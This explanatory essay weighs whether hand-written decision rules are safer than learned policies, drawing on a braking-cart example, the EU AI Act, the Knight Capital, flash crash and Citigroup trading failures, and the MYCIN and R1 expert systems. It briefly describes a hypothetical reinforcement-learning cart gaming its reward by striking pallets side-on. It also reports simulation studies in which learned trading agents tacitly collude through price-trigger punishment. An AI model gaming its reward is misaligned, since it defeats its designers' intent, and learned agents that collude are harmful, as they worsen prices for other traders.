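# Are hand-written strategies safer than learned policies?

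## What separates a written strategy from a learned policy, and what counts as safer?

An automated system's policy is the mapping from what it observes to what it does. A written strategy is a policy whose rules, thresholds and priorities a person set down explicitly, such as a thermostat's rule to turn the heating on below 19 degrees. A learned policy is one whose parameters an algorithm fitted to data or to a reward signal, such as the neural networks inside many self-driving cars. Many people assume that written strategies are safer. Both kinds are now used in trading, aviation, medicine and public administration, so this assumption affects which systems are closely scrutinized.

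A written strategy and a learned policy differ in where they came from, but mathematically they are the same sort of object. The textbook chapter *Policy Function Approximations and Policy Search* classes both if-then tables and neural networks as functions that map a state to an action.

### One braking rule built three ways

A cart carries boxes through a warehouse at 2 metres per second. It measures its speed *v* and the distance *d* to whatever is ahead, and it can brake or keep rolling.

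An engineer who writes the strategy starts from physics. The cart takes half a second to react, then slows by 2 metres per second every second, and the engineer adds half a metre for safety. The rule is to brake when *d* < 0.5*v* + *v*²/4 + 0.5, so at full speed the cart brakes when *d* is below 2.5 metres. A person chose every number in the rule. Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray call this approach explicit programming in *Algorithms for Decision Making* (2022), because the designer anticipates the scenarios and programs a response to each.

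For a learned version, the engineer might use supervised learning, recording ten thousand approaches by a skilled human driver and fitting a function that reproduces the driver's choices. Or the engineer could use reinforcement learning, where the cart practises in simulation, gaining a point for each delivery and losing a hundred for each collision. With both methods, the cart's behaviour comes from training, without anyone choosing the 2.5 metre distance.

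A computed policy falls between a written strategy and a learned policy. The designer writes a model of the world and a list of penalties, and an optimiser derives the behaviour. Suppose the floor is wet one day in twenty, which halves the cart's braking, and the penalty is 1,000 for a collision and 1 for a stop. The optimiser works backwards from the moment of contact and, for every speed and distance, compares the expected penalty of braking now with that of waiting. Waiting can save at most one stop, so the cart will brake whenever waiting would raise the chance of a collision by more than one in a thousand. The designer wrote that trade-off, and the optimiser derives the braking distance from it. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, a small textbook example, has the same structure. It sets a penalty of 1 if another aircraft comes within 50 metres and 0.01 for each change of advice to the pilot,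 so a hundred changes weigh as much as one near miss.

Most working systems combine written and learned parts. The cart's distance reading would probably come from a camera and a neural network trained to tell pallets from shadows, and the written rule would act on the network's output. If the network mistakes a pallet for a shadow, the rule won't be triggered. Designers also add written parts around learned ones. A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks each proposed action and can block or replace it. A fallback is a simple action, such as an immediate stop for the cart, that a system takes when its main strategy looks unsafe or is unavailable.

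### Written, readable, verified

People who call a written rule safe may mean that a person chose the behaviour, that a person can read the rule, or that somebody has verified the rule against a statement of what it should do. A system can have any one of these properties without the others.

A credit scorecard can look hand-written even when its points were learned from data. Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, print one that takes off 4 points for a monthly income of up to 3,000 and 29 points for two or more payments that were 30 to 59 days late. Anyone can read these rules, but lenders often get such points by fitting a statistical model to past borrowers. Learned decision trees also have explicit rules, yet they reach level 3 on Poretschkin and Naeven's scale, which runs from 0 for a mapping that people fixed entirely in advance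 to 4 for networks that learn their own features.

By contrast, the written logic of TCAS, the collision-alert system on large airliners, is complex but was tested extensively. The excerpt in Katie DC's lecture *Decision Making I* (2019) consists of nested conditions on variables with names like ITF.TAUV and G.ZTHR. Kochenderfer (2011) reported that this complexity made the logic difficult to revise. Its computed successor, ACAS X, was meant to make revision easier. Engineers gained confidence in TCAS by simulating a large collection of encounters, studying the problematic ones, adapting the logic by hand and running the simulations again (Kochenderfer, 2010). Without that sort of checking, human authorship guarantees little. People also wrote the code through which the trading firm Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes.

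### The case for written rules, and the case against

A defender of written rules can still point to several advantages. A reviewer can read the cart's rule and ask whether 2.5 metres is enough. The same speed and distance always produce the same answer, so an investigator can replay an accident. The cart can only brake or roll on, because the rule contains no third action. By contrast, SEBoK's *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, a page in a systems-engineering reference work, lists several attributes of AI, including reduced determinism, individual outputs that nobody can predict or explain, and vulnerability to slight changes in input.

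The written rule also isn't trained to maximise a score, which is probably the strongest point in its favour. Suppose the reinforcement-learning cart loses points only when its front bumper registers contact. It might learn a route that clips pallets with its side. This would be reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured objective without doing what the designer wanted. The written rule may be wrong too, but it didn't come from a search process that could exploit gaps in the scoring.

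Some of the other points are weaker than they sound. A trained network with frozen parameters can also repeat itself exactly, but its users have no assurance that a slightly different input will get a similar answer. Several hundred written rules can fire in an order that none of their writers expected, even though somebody approved each action. A computed policy, like a learned one, is exposed to bad scoring because an optimiser searched for it. If the designer leaves wet floors out of the model, the optimiser will cut the braking distance to what a dry floor allows.

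The case against written rules also starts with wet floors. With its braking halved, the cart needs 3 metres to stop, but the rule starts braking at 2.5, so the cart hits the pallet at about 1 metre per second. To prevent this, the rule's author would have had to think of wet floors. Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray concede that explicit programming may work well for simple problems, but say it places "a large burden on the designer to provide a complete strategy". In a 2022 Stanford HAI interview, *Designing Decision-Making Algorithms in an Uncertain World*, Kochenderfer added that people reason badly about low-probability events, and that nobody designing a self-driving car can anticipate every driving scenario or sensor failure. An optimiser can give each such event its due weight. Under the cart's computed policy, a 5 per cent chance of a wet floor is fifty times the threshold for braking,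 so the cart allows for one every day.

Kochenderfer went further and told the interviewer that rigorous analyses had shown computed collision avoidance to be safer and more efficient than anything a team of people could have produced on their own. He worked on such systems, and his claim about computed policies does not automatically extend to learned ones. His own textbook acknowledges that supervised learning generally cannot outdo human designers in new situations. An optimiser also accounts only for the uncertainties included in its model, and a designer who forgets wet floors when writing a rule can forget them when writing a model. This problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained or designed for and those it encounters, and it affects all three carts.

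### How the EU AI Act treats human-written rules

European law builds something like the intuition into its definitions. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies to "AI systems", and under Article 3(1) such a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". According to Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the term should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), approved in draft on 6 February and adopted on 29 July, give examples of systems that fall outside the definition.

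These guidelines exclude the cart with the hand-written rule from the definition because it follows fixed rules programmed by humans, and they include a cart driven by a neural network. The computed cart is harder to classify because the Commission counts "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques but excludes a chess program that searches ahead with the minimax algorithm and scores positions by a heuristic.

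Human authorship also does not determine whether a system counts as AI. The guidelines classify early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, even though programmers built them by encoding doctors' knowledge, but a later paragraph refers to "non-AI medical device expert systems".

Logistic regression, the simple statistical method behind many scorecards, has caused the most argument. The Commission names it in a paragraph on excluded systems because, it says, such models can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. Poretschkin and Naeven find that the text supports two readings. One excludes systems whose structure people fixed in advance, while the other includes anything fitted to data. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that the Act covers regression used for decisions about people, and that the Commission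 contradicts Recital 12, under which the capacity to infer itself goes beyond basic data processing. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) finds no obvious underlying logic to the examples.

Later amendments have not changed the definition. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which revised the Act in July 2026, changes Article 3 only by rewording "safety component" and adding two categories of smaller company. It also keeps a provision under which developers of high-risk AI systems built without model training must meet the data-quality rules only for their test data, so the legislators expect some untrained systems to be both AI and high-risk. The Commission also addressed the definition again in draft guidance on high-risk systems, which was open for consultation until 23 June 2026, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines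 on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

A system that does not meet the EU AI Act's definition of AI is not necessarily safe. If a benefits office replaced a fitted score with a hand-written one, the new score could fall outside the Act while claimants faced the same refusals. For systems that meet the definition, duties depend largely on their purpose, and the Commission expects the vast majority to face no requirements. The Act also does not provide a way to measure risk. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) found no specific method of calculating it in either the original impact assessment or the Commission's recent guidelines.

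### Safety as expected harm

A usable measure multiplies three quantities:

expected harm = exposure × failure rate × severity

Exposure is the amount of use, in hours, miles or orders. The failure rate is failures per unit of use, and severity is the harm one failure does before somebody or something stops it. Koopman and Wagner (2016) report in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* that New York's 13,437 taxis averaged 70,000 miles a year each, or 941 million miles in all. In 2015 the taxis had 7 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, a rate of one per 134 million miles.

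They use the figures to show how hard it is to establish a low crash rate. Testers would have to drive roughly three times that distance, some 400 million miles, without a critical crash before they could be confident that a new fleet was as good. Simulation is cheaper, but the test has to be closed-loop, meaning that the system's actions change what it senses next. Replaying recorded approaches to the cart would never show what happens when the system itself brakes late.

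Severity depends on a policy's surroundings as much as on the policy itself, which makes it easy to overlook. For a fault that repeats until someone intervenes, severity is roughly the number of copies running, times the wrong actions each copy takes per minute, times the minutes until they stop, times the harm per action. Identical software has identical faults, so a thousand machines can go wrong together.

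Suppose two systems each run for a million hours. System A fails once every 1,000 hours, and each failure spoils one job worth $200. System B fails once every 100,000 hours, but it runs as 500 copies. When it fails, each copy makes two wrong payments a minute, losing $5 on each, for half an hour until an engineer shuts it off. The third column shows B with an automatic cut-off after one minute.

| | System A | System B | B with cut-off |
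|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in a million hours | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Harm per failure | $200 | $150,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected harm | $200,000 | $1,500,000 | $50,000 |

B does seven and a half times as much harm as A without the cut-off and a quarter as much with it, although B's policy is the same in both cases. Either system could be the written one. A firm that could not survive a single loss of $150,000 has more reason to prefer A than the average harm suggests.

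### Specification errors and implementation errors

A specification states what a system is supposed to do. If the cart brakes 2.5 metres from a pallet, as specified, but slides into it on a wet floor, that is a specification error, because the specified distance was too short. Suppose instead that the sensor reports feet and the programmer treats the number as metres. At 2.5 metres from the pallet the reading is 8.2, so the cart doesn't brake until the reading drops to 2.5, when the pallet is only 76 centimetres away. The cart travels farther than that before its brakes engage. This is an implementation error, because the system didn't do what was specified.

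The distinction affects what investigators count. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), writing on safety validation, define a failure as any violation of the specification. The wet-floor crash is not a failure by that definition, so a count of violations would make any rule that correctly follows a bad specification look safer than it is. Expected harm has to include harm from errors in the specification as well as from violations of it.

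Whether something is called a specification or an implementation also depends on the level of design. *Software Testing and Analysis* (Pezzè and Young, 2008) points out that once engineers have checked a detailed design against the overall design, it can serve as the specification for the next step. The braking formula is a bad implementation of "do not hit anything", but it is also the specification for the programmer who codes it.

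The training data and the reward make up much of a learned policy's specification. The cart that clips pallets with its side has a specification error, because the reward left out side contact. If a network trained on good examples still mistakes a pallet for a shadow, that is closer to an implementation error, even though every line of the training code may be correct.

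## How did Knight Capital's order router lose $460 million in 45 minutes?

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, its order router, which ran on hand-written code, made unintended trades for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, described what happened in a 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

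### From a disused function to 4 million trades

The router, SMARS, took in "parent" orders and split each into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges and other trading venues. One of its old functions, Power Peg, used a counter of the shares already traded to stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers, where other code could still call it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier step in the router's sequence and did not retest Power Peg, which no longer had a way to stop when the parent order was filled.

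Seven years later, the New York Stock Exchange was about to open a programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote new router code for it to replace Power Peg, and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Setting the flag to "yes" ran the new code on updated servers but still ran Power Peg on any server without the update. Knight began copying the new code in stages onto the router's eight servers on 27 July, but a technician missed one. No second person checked the work, and no written procedure required it.

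At about 8:01 that morning, some pre-market orders began to trigger automatic e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight's system sent 97 of these to a group of staff before trading opened at 9:30. The e-mails were a warning, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them.

Once the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but that information never reached the router. The faulty code turned 212 parent orders into 4 million executions, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks.

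Senior staff saw large positions building up at the open but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, presumably because they suspected the latest change. The reused flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

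Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and owed about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, which it had sold without owning. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by over 10 per cent, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

### How fast the money went

The loss averaged about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. Each parent order led to almost 19,000 executions on average. The router made about 1,480 executions a second, each for about 99 shares, and each eventually cost Knight around $115. The total loss was severe because the router kept repeating an error that was trivial for a firm of Knight's size. At the average rate, halting the router after one minute would have avoided 98 per cent of the loss.

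Knight had set a gross position limit of $2 million on the 33 Account, the internal holding account where the unwanted shares accumulated. The limit could have triggered a halt, but it wasn't connected to anything that could block orders. By the end, the positions came to $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. If the account started empty and filled evenly, it grew by about $2.5 million a second and passed the limit in 0.8 seconds. It probably filled more slowly at first, since the failed repair spread the fault to more servers, but even at an eighth of the average pace it would have reached $2 million in under seven seconds. Knight lost about 7 cents per dollar of position. At that rate, stopping at $2 million would have meant a loss of about $140,000, plus any losses on orders that traded while the cut-off took effect.

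### The missing controls

US law already required much of this. The SEC had adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. It obliges them to keep controls that stop erroneous or duplicate orders, and orders that would take the firm past a preset capital limit. The chief executive must certify the controls every year. The SEC found that Knight lacked:

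- a check comparing the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it
- a firm-wide capital limit that automatically blocked further orders
- any link between the 33 Account's limit and such a block
- a procedure for halting the router when its own output went wrong
- automatic alerts on its main risk screen, which showed positions without their limits and lagged when trading was heavy
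- a second person's review of new router code, and a protocol for testing old code left on the servers
- guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system

Knight capped how far an order's price could stray from the market, but the cap didn't cover orders that, like the 212, arrived before the open for the opening auction. The firm was also familiar with automatic cut-offs, because one of its trading groups used them to shut down certain strategies that exceeded their loss limits.

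Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend disaster drill and lost nearly $7.5 million on the quotes it generated on Monday morning. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether others could also send bad orders. It later paid a $12 million penalty over the 2012 event, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

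Some of the SEC's list is open to dispute. A finance blog post from October 2013, *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, ranks the untested 2005 change as the biggest failure and the technician's slip as perhaps the least serious. It also objects to the demand for checks inside the router. Code that only other code can call, it argues, would not normally repeat its caller's checks, any more than every routine in a program should ask for the password again. That is fair for checks on inputs, but the 212 incoming orders were valid and the fault arose inside the router, so no upstream check could have caught it. A simple runtime monitor that compared what went in with what came out would have caught it, without needing any knowledge of Power Peg.

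### Would a learned trader have avoided it?

Two steps in the failure happened partly because the strategy was hand-written code. Old functions can remain in a program, so Power Peg could sit unused for nine years and then run. The rule for when to stop also depended on a single counter, which an edit made for other reasons could disconnect. A trained network has no single line of code that contains its stopping rule, so this particular accident is less likely.

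A learned trader could still fail this way, because it would get its count of completed shares from ordinary software. If that count stuck at zero, the order would appear unfilled, and the policy would quite likely keep sending orders unless its training had included stuck counters.

The other failures would have hurt a learned trader about as much. Somebody would still have to copy its parameter file to eight servers, and an old version left on the eighth could misread a setting whose meaning had changed. The unread e-mails and the unconnected limit had nothing to do with whether the strategy was hand-written or learned. In the terms used earlier, Knight suffered an implementation error, since nobody specified endless orders, and it lost most of the $460 million because it had nothing in place to stop them.

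Because the code was readable, investigators could later trace the loss to a change made in 2005. Its readability helped Knight little during the 45 minutes. Nobody acted on the e-mails that named the faulty function, and the technicians removed the code that worked.

### The flash crash: an algorithm that did what it was told

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, then recovered most of the loss that afternoon. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) traced the start of the fall to a written selling rule. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) has an edited summary of their joint report.

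At 2:32 p.m., when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time", and completed the sale in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

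The algorithm was flawed because it treated high trading volume as a sign of plentiful buyers. High-frequency traders, firms that trade very rapidly and hold small positions, bought the first contracts and then began trading them among themselves. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The algorithm set its target at 9 per cent of volume, so those trades alone would raise its next target by about 2,400 contracts, twelve times what the traders had absorbed. The price fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. The algorithm worked as designed, so this was a specification error.

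Written safety limits both steadied and disrupted trading that afternoon. At 2:45:28 an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, and the price stabilised when trading resumed. But many firms' own systems had also paused, and some firms then stopped trading individual shares. With so few buyers and sellers left, some shares traded at a cent and others at $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

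CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, rejected the regulators' account. It called the orders legitimate hedging and pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3 per cent of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume while they were being traded. It also said the supposed single trade was hundreds of smaller orders. Waddell & Reed, the fund manager widely blamed for the sale, said in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* that the E-Mini had rallied during its trade.

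These figures don't rule out the algorithm as a cause. Its setting would produce a share just under 9 per cent in any market, and the total volume included contracts that traders were passing back and forth. Net sales are more informative. Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term sellers sold over 80,000 contracts net, while long-term buyers took about 50,000. The algorithm sold 35,000, more than the difference between the two. The rally is also consistent with this, since the algorithm kept selling for about six minutes after the pause, while prices rose.

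How much others contributed is less clear. In 2015 the authorities arrested a futures trader who, according to the CFTC, had also played a part. After the arrest, CME Group said it might review its position on the flash crash, Fox Business reported in *CME Group Says It May Review Flash Crash Stance After Sarao Arrest*.

### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

Citigroup's London trading arm had far more limits in place than Knight, so its accident of 2 May 2022 is a useful test of what written limits do. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares typed 58 million into the field for index units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system assembled a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

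The trader checked the total, but a price feed was down and the field the trader looked at used a default price of minus 1, so it showed minus 58,000,000, which looked right. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with 18 visible at a time. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of them came from hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest came from soft blocks. The trader overrode all the soft blocks at once and confirmed a final screen that showed a remaining value of about $196 billion.

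| Written control | Setting that day | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks on each order | $2 billion or 200 million shares | Stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Soft block on the whole basket | $100 million | Gave a warning without the basket's value; the trader overrode it |
| Hard block on the whole basket | None in London; $4 billion in New York | Would have cancelled everything |
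| Hard block on orders large relative to a stock's daily trading | 95% of average volume, but only for orders that bypassed the trading algorithms | Would have cancelled everything left in the basket |
| Suspension after a price move | 15%, up from 5% since March 2020 | Suspended 8 orders worth $2.4 billion |
| All suspensions during trading, including price moves | Four separate controls | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion |

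The trading algorithm also limited the damage just by splitting each order into pieces spread over the day. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the orders about 14 minutes after selling began. By then, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, or 0.3 per cent of the mistaken basket, and a broad index of European shares had fallen just over 4 per cent from its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million, roughly a tenth of Knight's loss, and the two regulators fined it a total of almost £62 million.

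Human monitoring added very little protection. One team didn't escalate 284 alerts about large orders, and another team's system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The Prudential Regulation Authority also criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time, without following a trade through all of them.

The outcome depended on where Citigroup had put its hard limits, not on whether a person had written the selling algorithm. Citigroup had used a hard limit on whole baskets in New York since 2013 but had not extended it to London. The FCA notes that the algorithm performed as Citigroup expected, and a learned one given the same order would have had the same $189 billion to sell.

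### Learned traders that collude

The evidence on learned traders comes from simulated markets and concerns a slower kind of harm than Knight Capital's loss. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that trading algorithms can learn to hold back from competing with each other, although nobody programs them to and they cannot communicate.

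In the basic set-up, two algorithms trade an asset whose true value they know, alongside traders who buy and sell at random, investors who respond only to price, and a market maker who sets the price. The algorithms earn more if both hold back, because trading heavily on what they know moves the price towards the true value and shrinks their profit. But each could earn still more by trading heavily while the other holds back.

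Each algorithm uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table with an estimated value for every order size in every situation, and after each trade it updates one entry:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit just made + ρ × best value available next period)

Here α (0.01) sets how much weight one trade gets, and ρ (0.95) sets how much weight the future gets. The algorithm usually picks the order size with the highest value but sometimes tries one at random, and it does this less often as training goes on. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions per experiment and stopped only when no strategy had changed for a million periods. They scored collusion from 0 (competitive profits) to 1 (the profits of a perfect cartel).

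With few random traders in the market, the collusion score averaged about 0.75. This meant profits were about 10 per cent above the competitive level, compared with about 13 per cent for a perfect cartel. When the researchers pushed the price off course, the algorithms did not respond to a small disturbance. After larger ones, both traded aggressively for about two periods and then resumed holding back. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, and the threat of aggressive trading makes cheating unprofitable. To test whether this strategy sustained the extra profits, the researchers removed the previous price from the algorithms' inputs, and the collusion score fell to zero.

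When there was a lot of random trading, the algorithms earned extra profits for a different reason. An aggressive order that did badly by chance got a very low value in the table, so the algorithm rarely tried it again. One that did well by chance got too high a value, but the algorithm kept using it, which corrected the value. Over time both algorithms came to trade too cautiously, and each profited from the other's caution. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". Both forms of collusion made the simulated market less liquid and its prices less accurate.

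In a newer experiment, *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) used neural networks instead of tables. They trained ten pairs of agents. Each agent had to sell 100 units over ten periods without seeing the other's trades. In all ten pairs, both agents sold at lower cost than competitive theory predicts. The researchers then forced one agent to make a different first trade, chosen to lower its costs if the other agent didn't react. The other agent sold faster over the next four periods, which cost the first agent more than it had gained. This happened in every pair, whichever agent was forced to change. The simulated prices, unlike real ones, contained almost no random noise.

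Neither study documents a loss in a live market, so neither shows how often learned traders fail or how much those failures cost. We know about the three accidents because they went so badly, so they don't give a failure rate for written strategies either.

It is also disputed whether the behaviour is collusion. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. The question matters legally because antitrust enforcers look for communication or shared intent, and these algorithms have neither. It matters less to the traders who get worse prices. A person who wrote a price-trigger strategy by hand would have to do so deliberately, and an investigator could find the rule in the code. The learned version isn't quite reward hacking, because the algorithms earned the profit they were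 meant to earn, though at other traders' expense.

The limits that Knight lacked would not help against collusion between trading algorithms. Colluding algorithms place smaller orders than competing ones, so they would stay well within any cap on positions. Hiding past prices from the algorithms worked in the simulation when there was little random trading. When there was a lot, the algorithms already made almost no use of past prices, so hiding them would presumably change nothing.

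## How did expert systems fail, and were the failures mild?

An expert system is a program that applies a specialist's knowledge, usually in the form of if-then rules, to a narrow task. Two of the best-documented examples are MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, and R1, which configured orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Both were hand-written strategies with hundreds of rules. Unlike Knight's router, they passed their output to a person who could reject it, so if their failures were mild, that may be due as much to the person as to the rules.

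### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

MYCIN works backwards from a question, as van Melle explains in *The Structure of the MYCIN System* (1978). To identify an organism, it collects every rule that draws a conclusion about identity and tests each rule's conditions. If a condition depends on a fact the program doesn't have, it looks for other rules that would settle that fact and asks the doctor if those fail.

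Each fact and most rules carry a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). One rule printed by Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, has three conditions: the organism stains gram-negative, is rod-shaped and grows in oxygen. If all three hold, the rule concludes with a certainty of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. Suppose the certainties of the three conditions are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. MYCIN takes the lowest and multiplies it by the rule's own certainty:

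0.8 × min(1.0, 0.8, 0.6) = 0.48

If any condition had scored 0.2 or less, MYCIN would have ignored the rule. When a second rule supports the same conclusion, the program multiplies that rule's certainty by the remaining doubt and adds the result to the total. A second rule with a certainty of 0.4 would raise the total from 0.48 to 0.48 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.48), or about 0.69.

The early version of MYCIN occasionally drew wrong inferences because of how it combined evidence, and nobody could have found these errors by reading the rules one at a time. The program added up the evidence for a conclusion, added up the evidence against it, and subtracted the second total from the first. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, eight or nine supporting rules could bring the total to 0.999, but a single opposing rule worth 0.8 cut it to 0.199. That was just under the threshold of 0.2, so the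 program dropped the conclusion. The developers changed the formula in about 1977, and the same evidence then came to 0.99.

The program's certainty in a conclusion could also depend on how an expert wrote the rules. An expert could write "if A or B or C, then D" as one rule or as three. When all three facts are present and each rule has a certainty of 0.5, the single rule gives D a certainty of 0.5, while the three separate rules together give 0.875. The developers knew about this but never saw a clear need to fix it.

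The numbers were also harder to interpret than the rules they were attached to. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, most certainty factors combined how likely something was with how much it mattered, so a reviewer who saw 0.8 could not tell how much of it was probability. For example, the rules gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in burn patients because it is often fatal and resists common antibiotics.

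### MYCIN's advice in a blinded test

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors on ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose the cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one case each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. The researchers gave the same written summaries to MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a specialist in training, a resident and a medical student. Including the treatment the patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions for each case.

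Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, in random order and a standard format, without knowing that one prescriber was a computer. They marked each as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most judges, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable infection |
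|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, although it led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. Its prescriptions did not get majority approval from the judges in three cases, but these look more like disagreements than blunders. MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone in all three, while many judges wanted two drugs. In one of these cases, half the judges had chosen penicillin themselves. MYCIN also prescribed sparingly. Neither MYCIN nor the patients' own doctors missed a treatable infection, but the doctors gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

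Ten cases are too few to establish that dangerous errors are rare. A program that missed a quarter of such infections would miss none in ten cases about one time in eighteen. The developers had also tested MYCIN on several hundred other cases, with good results. But every patient in the blinded test had meningitis, the condition the rules covered, so the study could not show how MYCIN would behave with a patient who had a different condition.

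No hospital adopted MYCIN for routine care. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) reported that it was running in a research setting and needed further evaluation before clinical use. Three years later, Yu and colleagues still listed its acceptability to doctors, its effect on patients, its cost and its legal implications as open questions. It was also laborious to use because doctors had to type answers to dozens of questions, from the patient's age to the shape of each organism. MYCIN has no record of harming patients, but we can't infer a low failure rate from that because it was never used in routine care.

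### R1 and the cost of keeping rules correct

R1, which DEC later called XCON, went into daily use. DEC let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most of its VAX computers were one of a kind, and orders often lacked essential parts. R1 added the missing parts to each order and drew diagrams showing where everything went. DEC had already failed to automate the job with conventional programming.

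*The Formative Years*, by R1's author, McDermott, describes a formal test of the program in late 1979. Six experts checked its output on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easily fixed. Ten of them involved finer detail than human configurers worked out. DEC began using R1 in January 1980 and expected it to soon get at least 90 per cent of orders right. But between May and December, staff filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of the orders.

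Those reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the order as entered, and confusion by the person reporting. If the first three count as R1's faults, it got about 24 per cent of orders wrong, about the same rate as in the test. McDermott concluded that R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

R1 also had a specification error. Its designers had built it to add the missing parts to incomplete orders, which made up about a fifth of the total. But the assembly plants built what they could from the parts ordered and asked the customer about the rest, so R1's diagrams for those orders were useless to them. The fix took less than one person-month of work and about 50 new rules.

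These failures did little damage, mainly because the person who had previously configured DEC's VAX-11/780 by hand became R1's "supervisor" and examined its diagrams before technicians built anything. A mistake the supervisor missed could still be costly. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) notes that a wrongly configured order could cause a long delay while the customer waited for parts, and that customers paid only once their machines worked.

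The lasting problem was maintenance. The early rule counts below come from McDermott, and the later ones come from Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, Bobrow and colleagues, and Wright (1993).

| Date | Rules | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Special cases |
| June 1980 | 500 | Complete rewrite |
| December 1980 | 850 | Missing knowledge, floor plans, customers' special requirements |
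| About 1984 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 models made in the US |
| 1986 | 3,500 | The more complicated PDP-11 family |
| By 1993 | Up to 6,000 | Some estimates of the peak |

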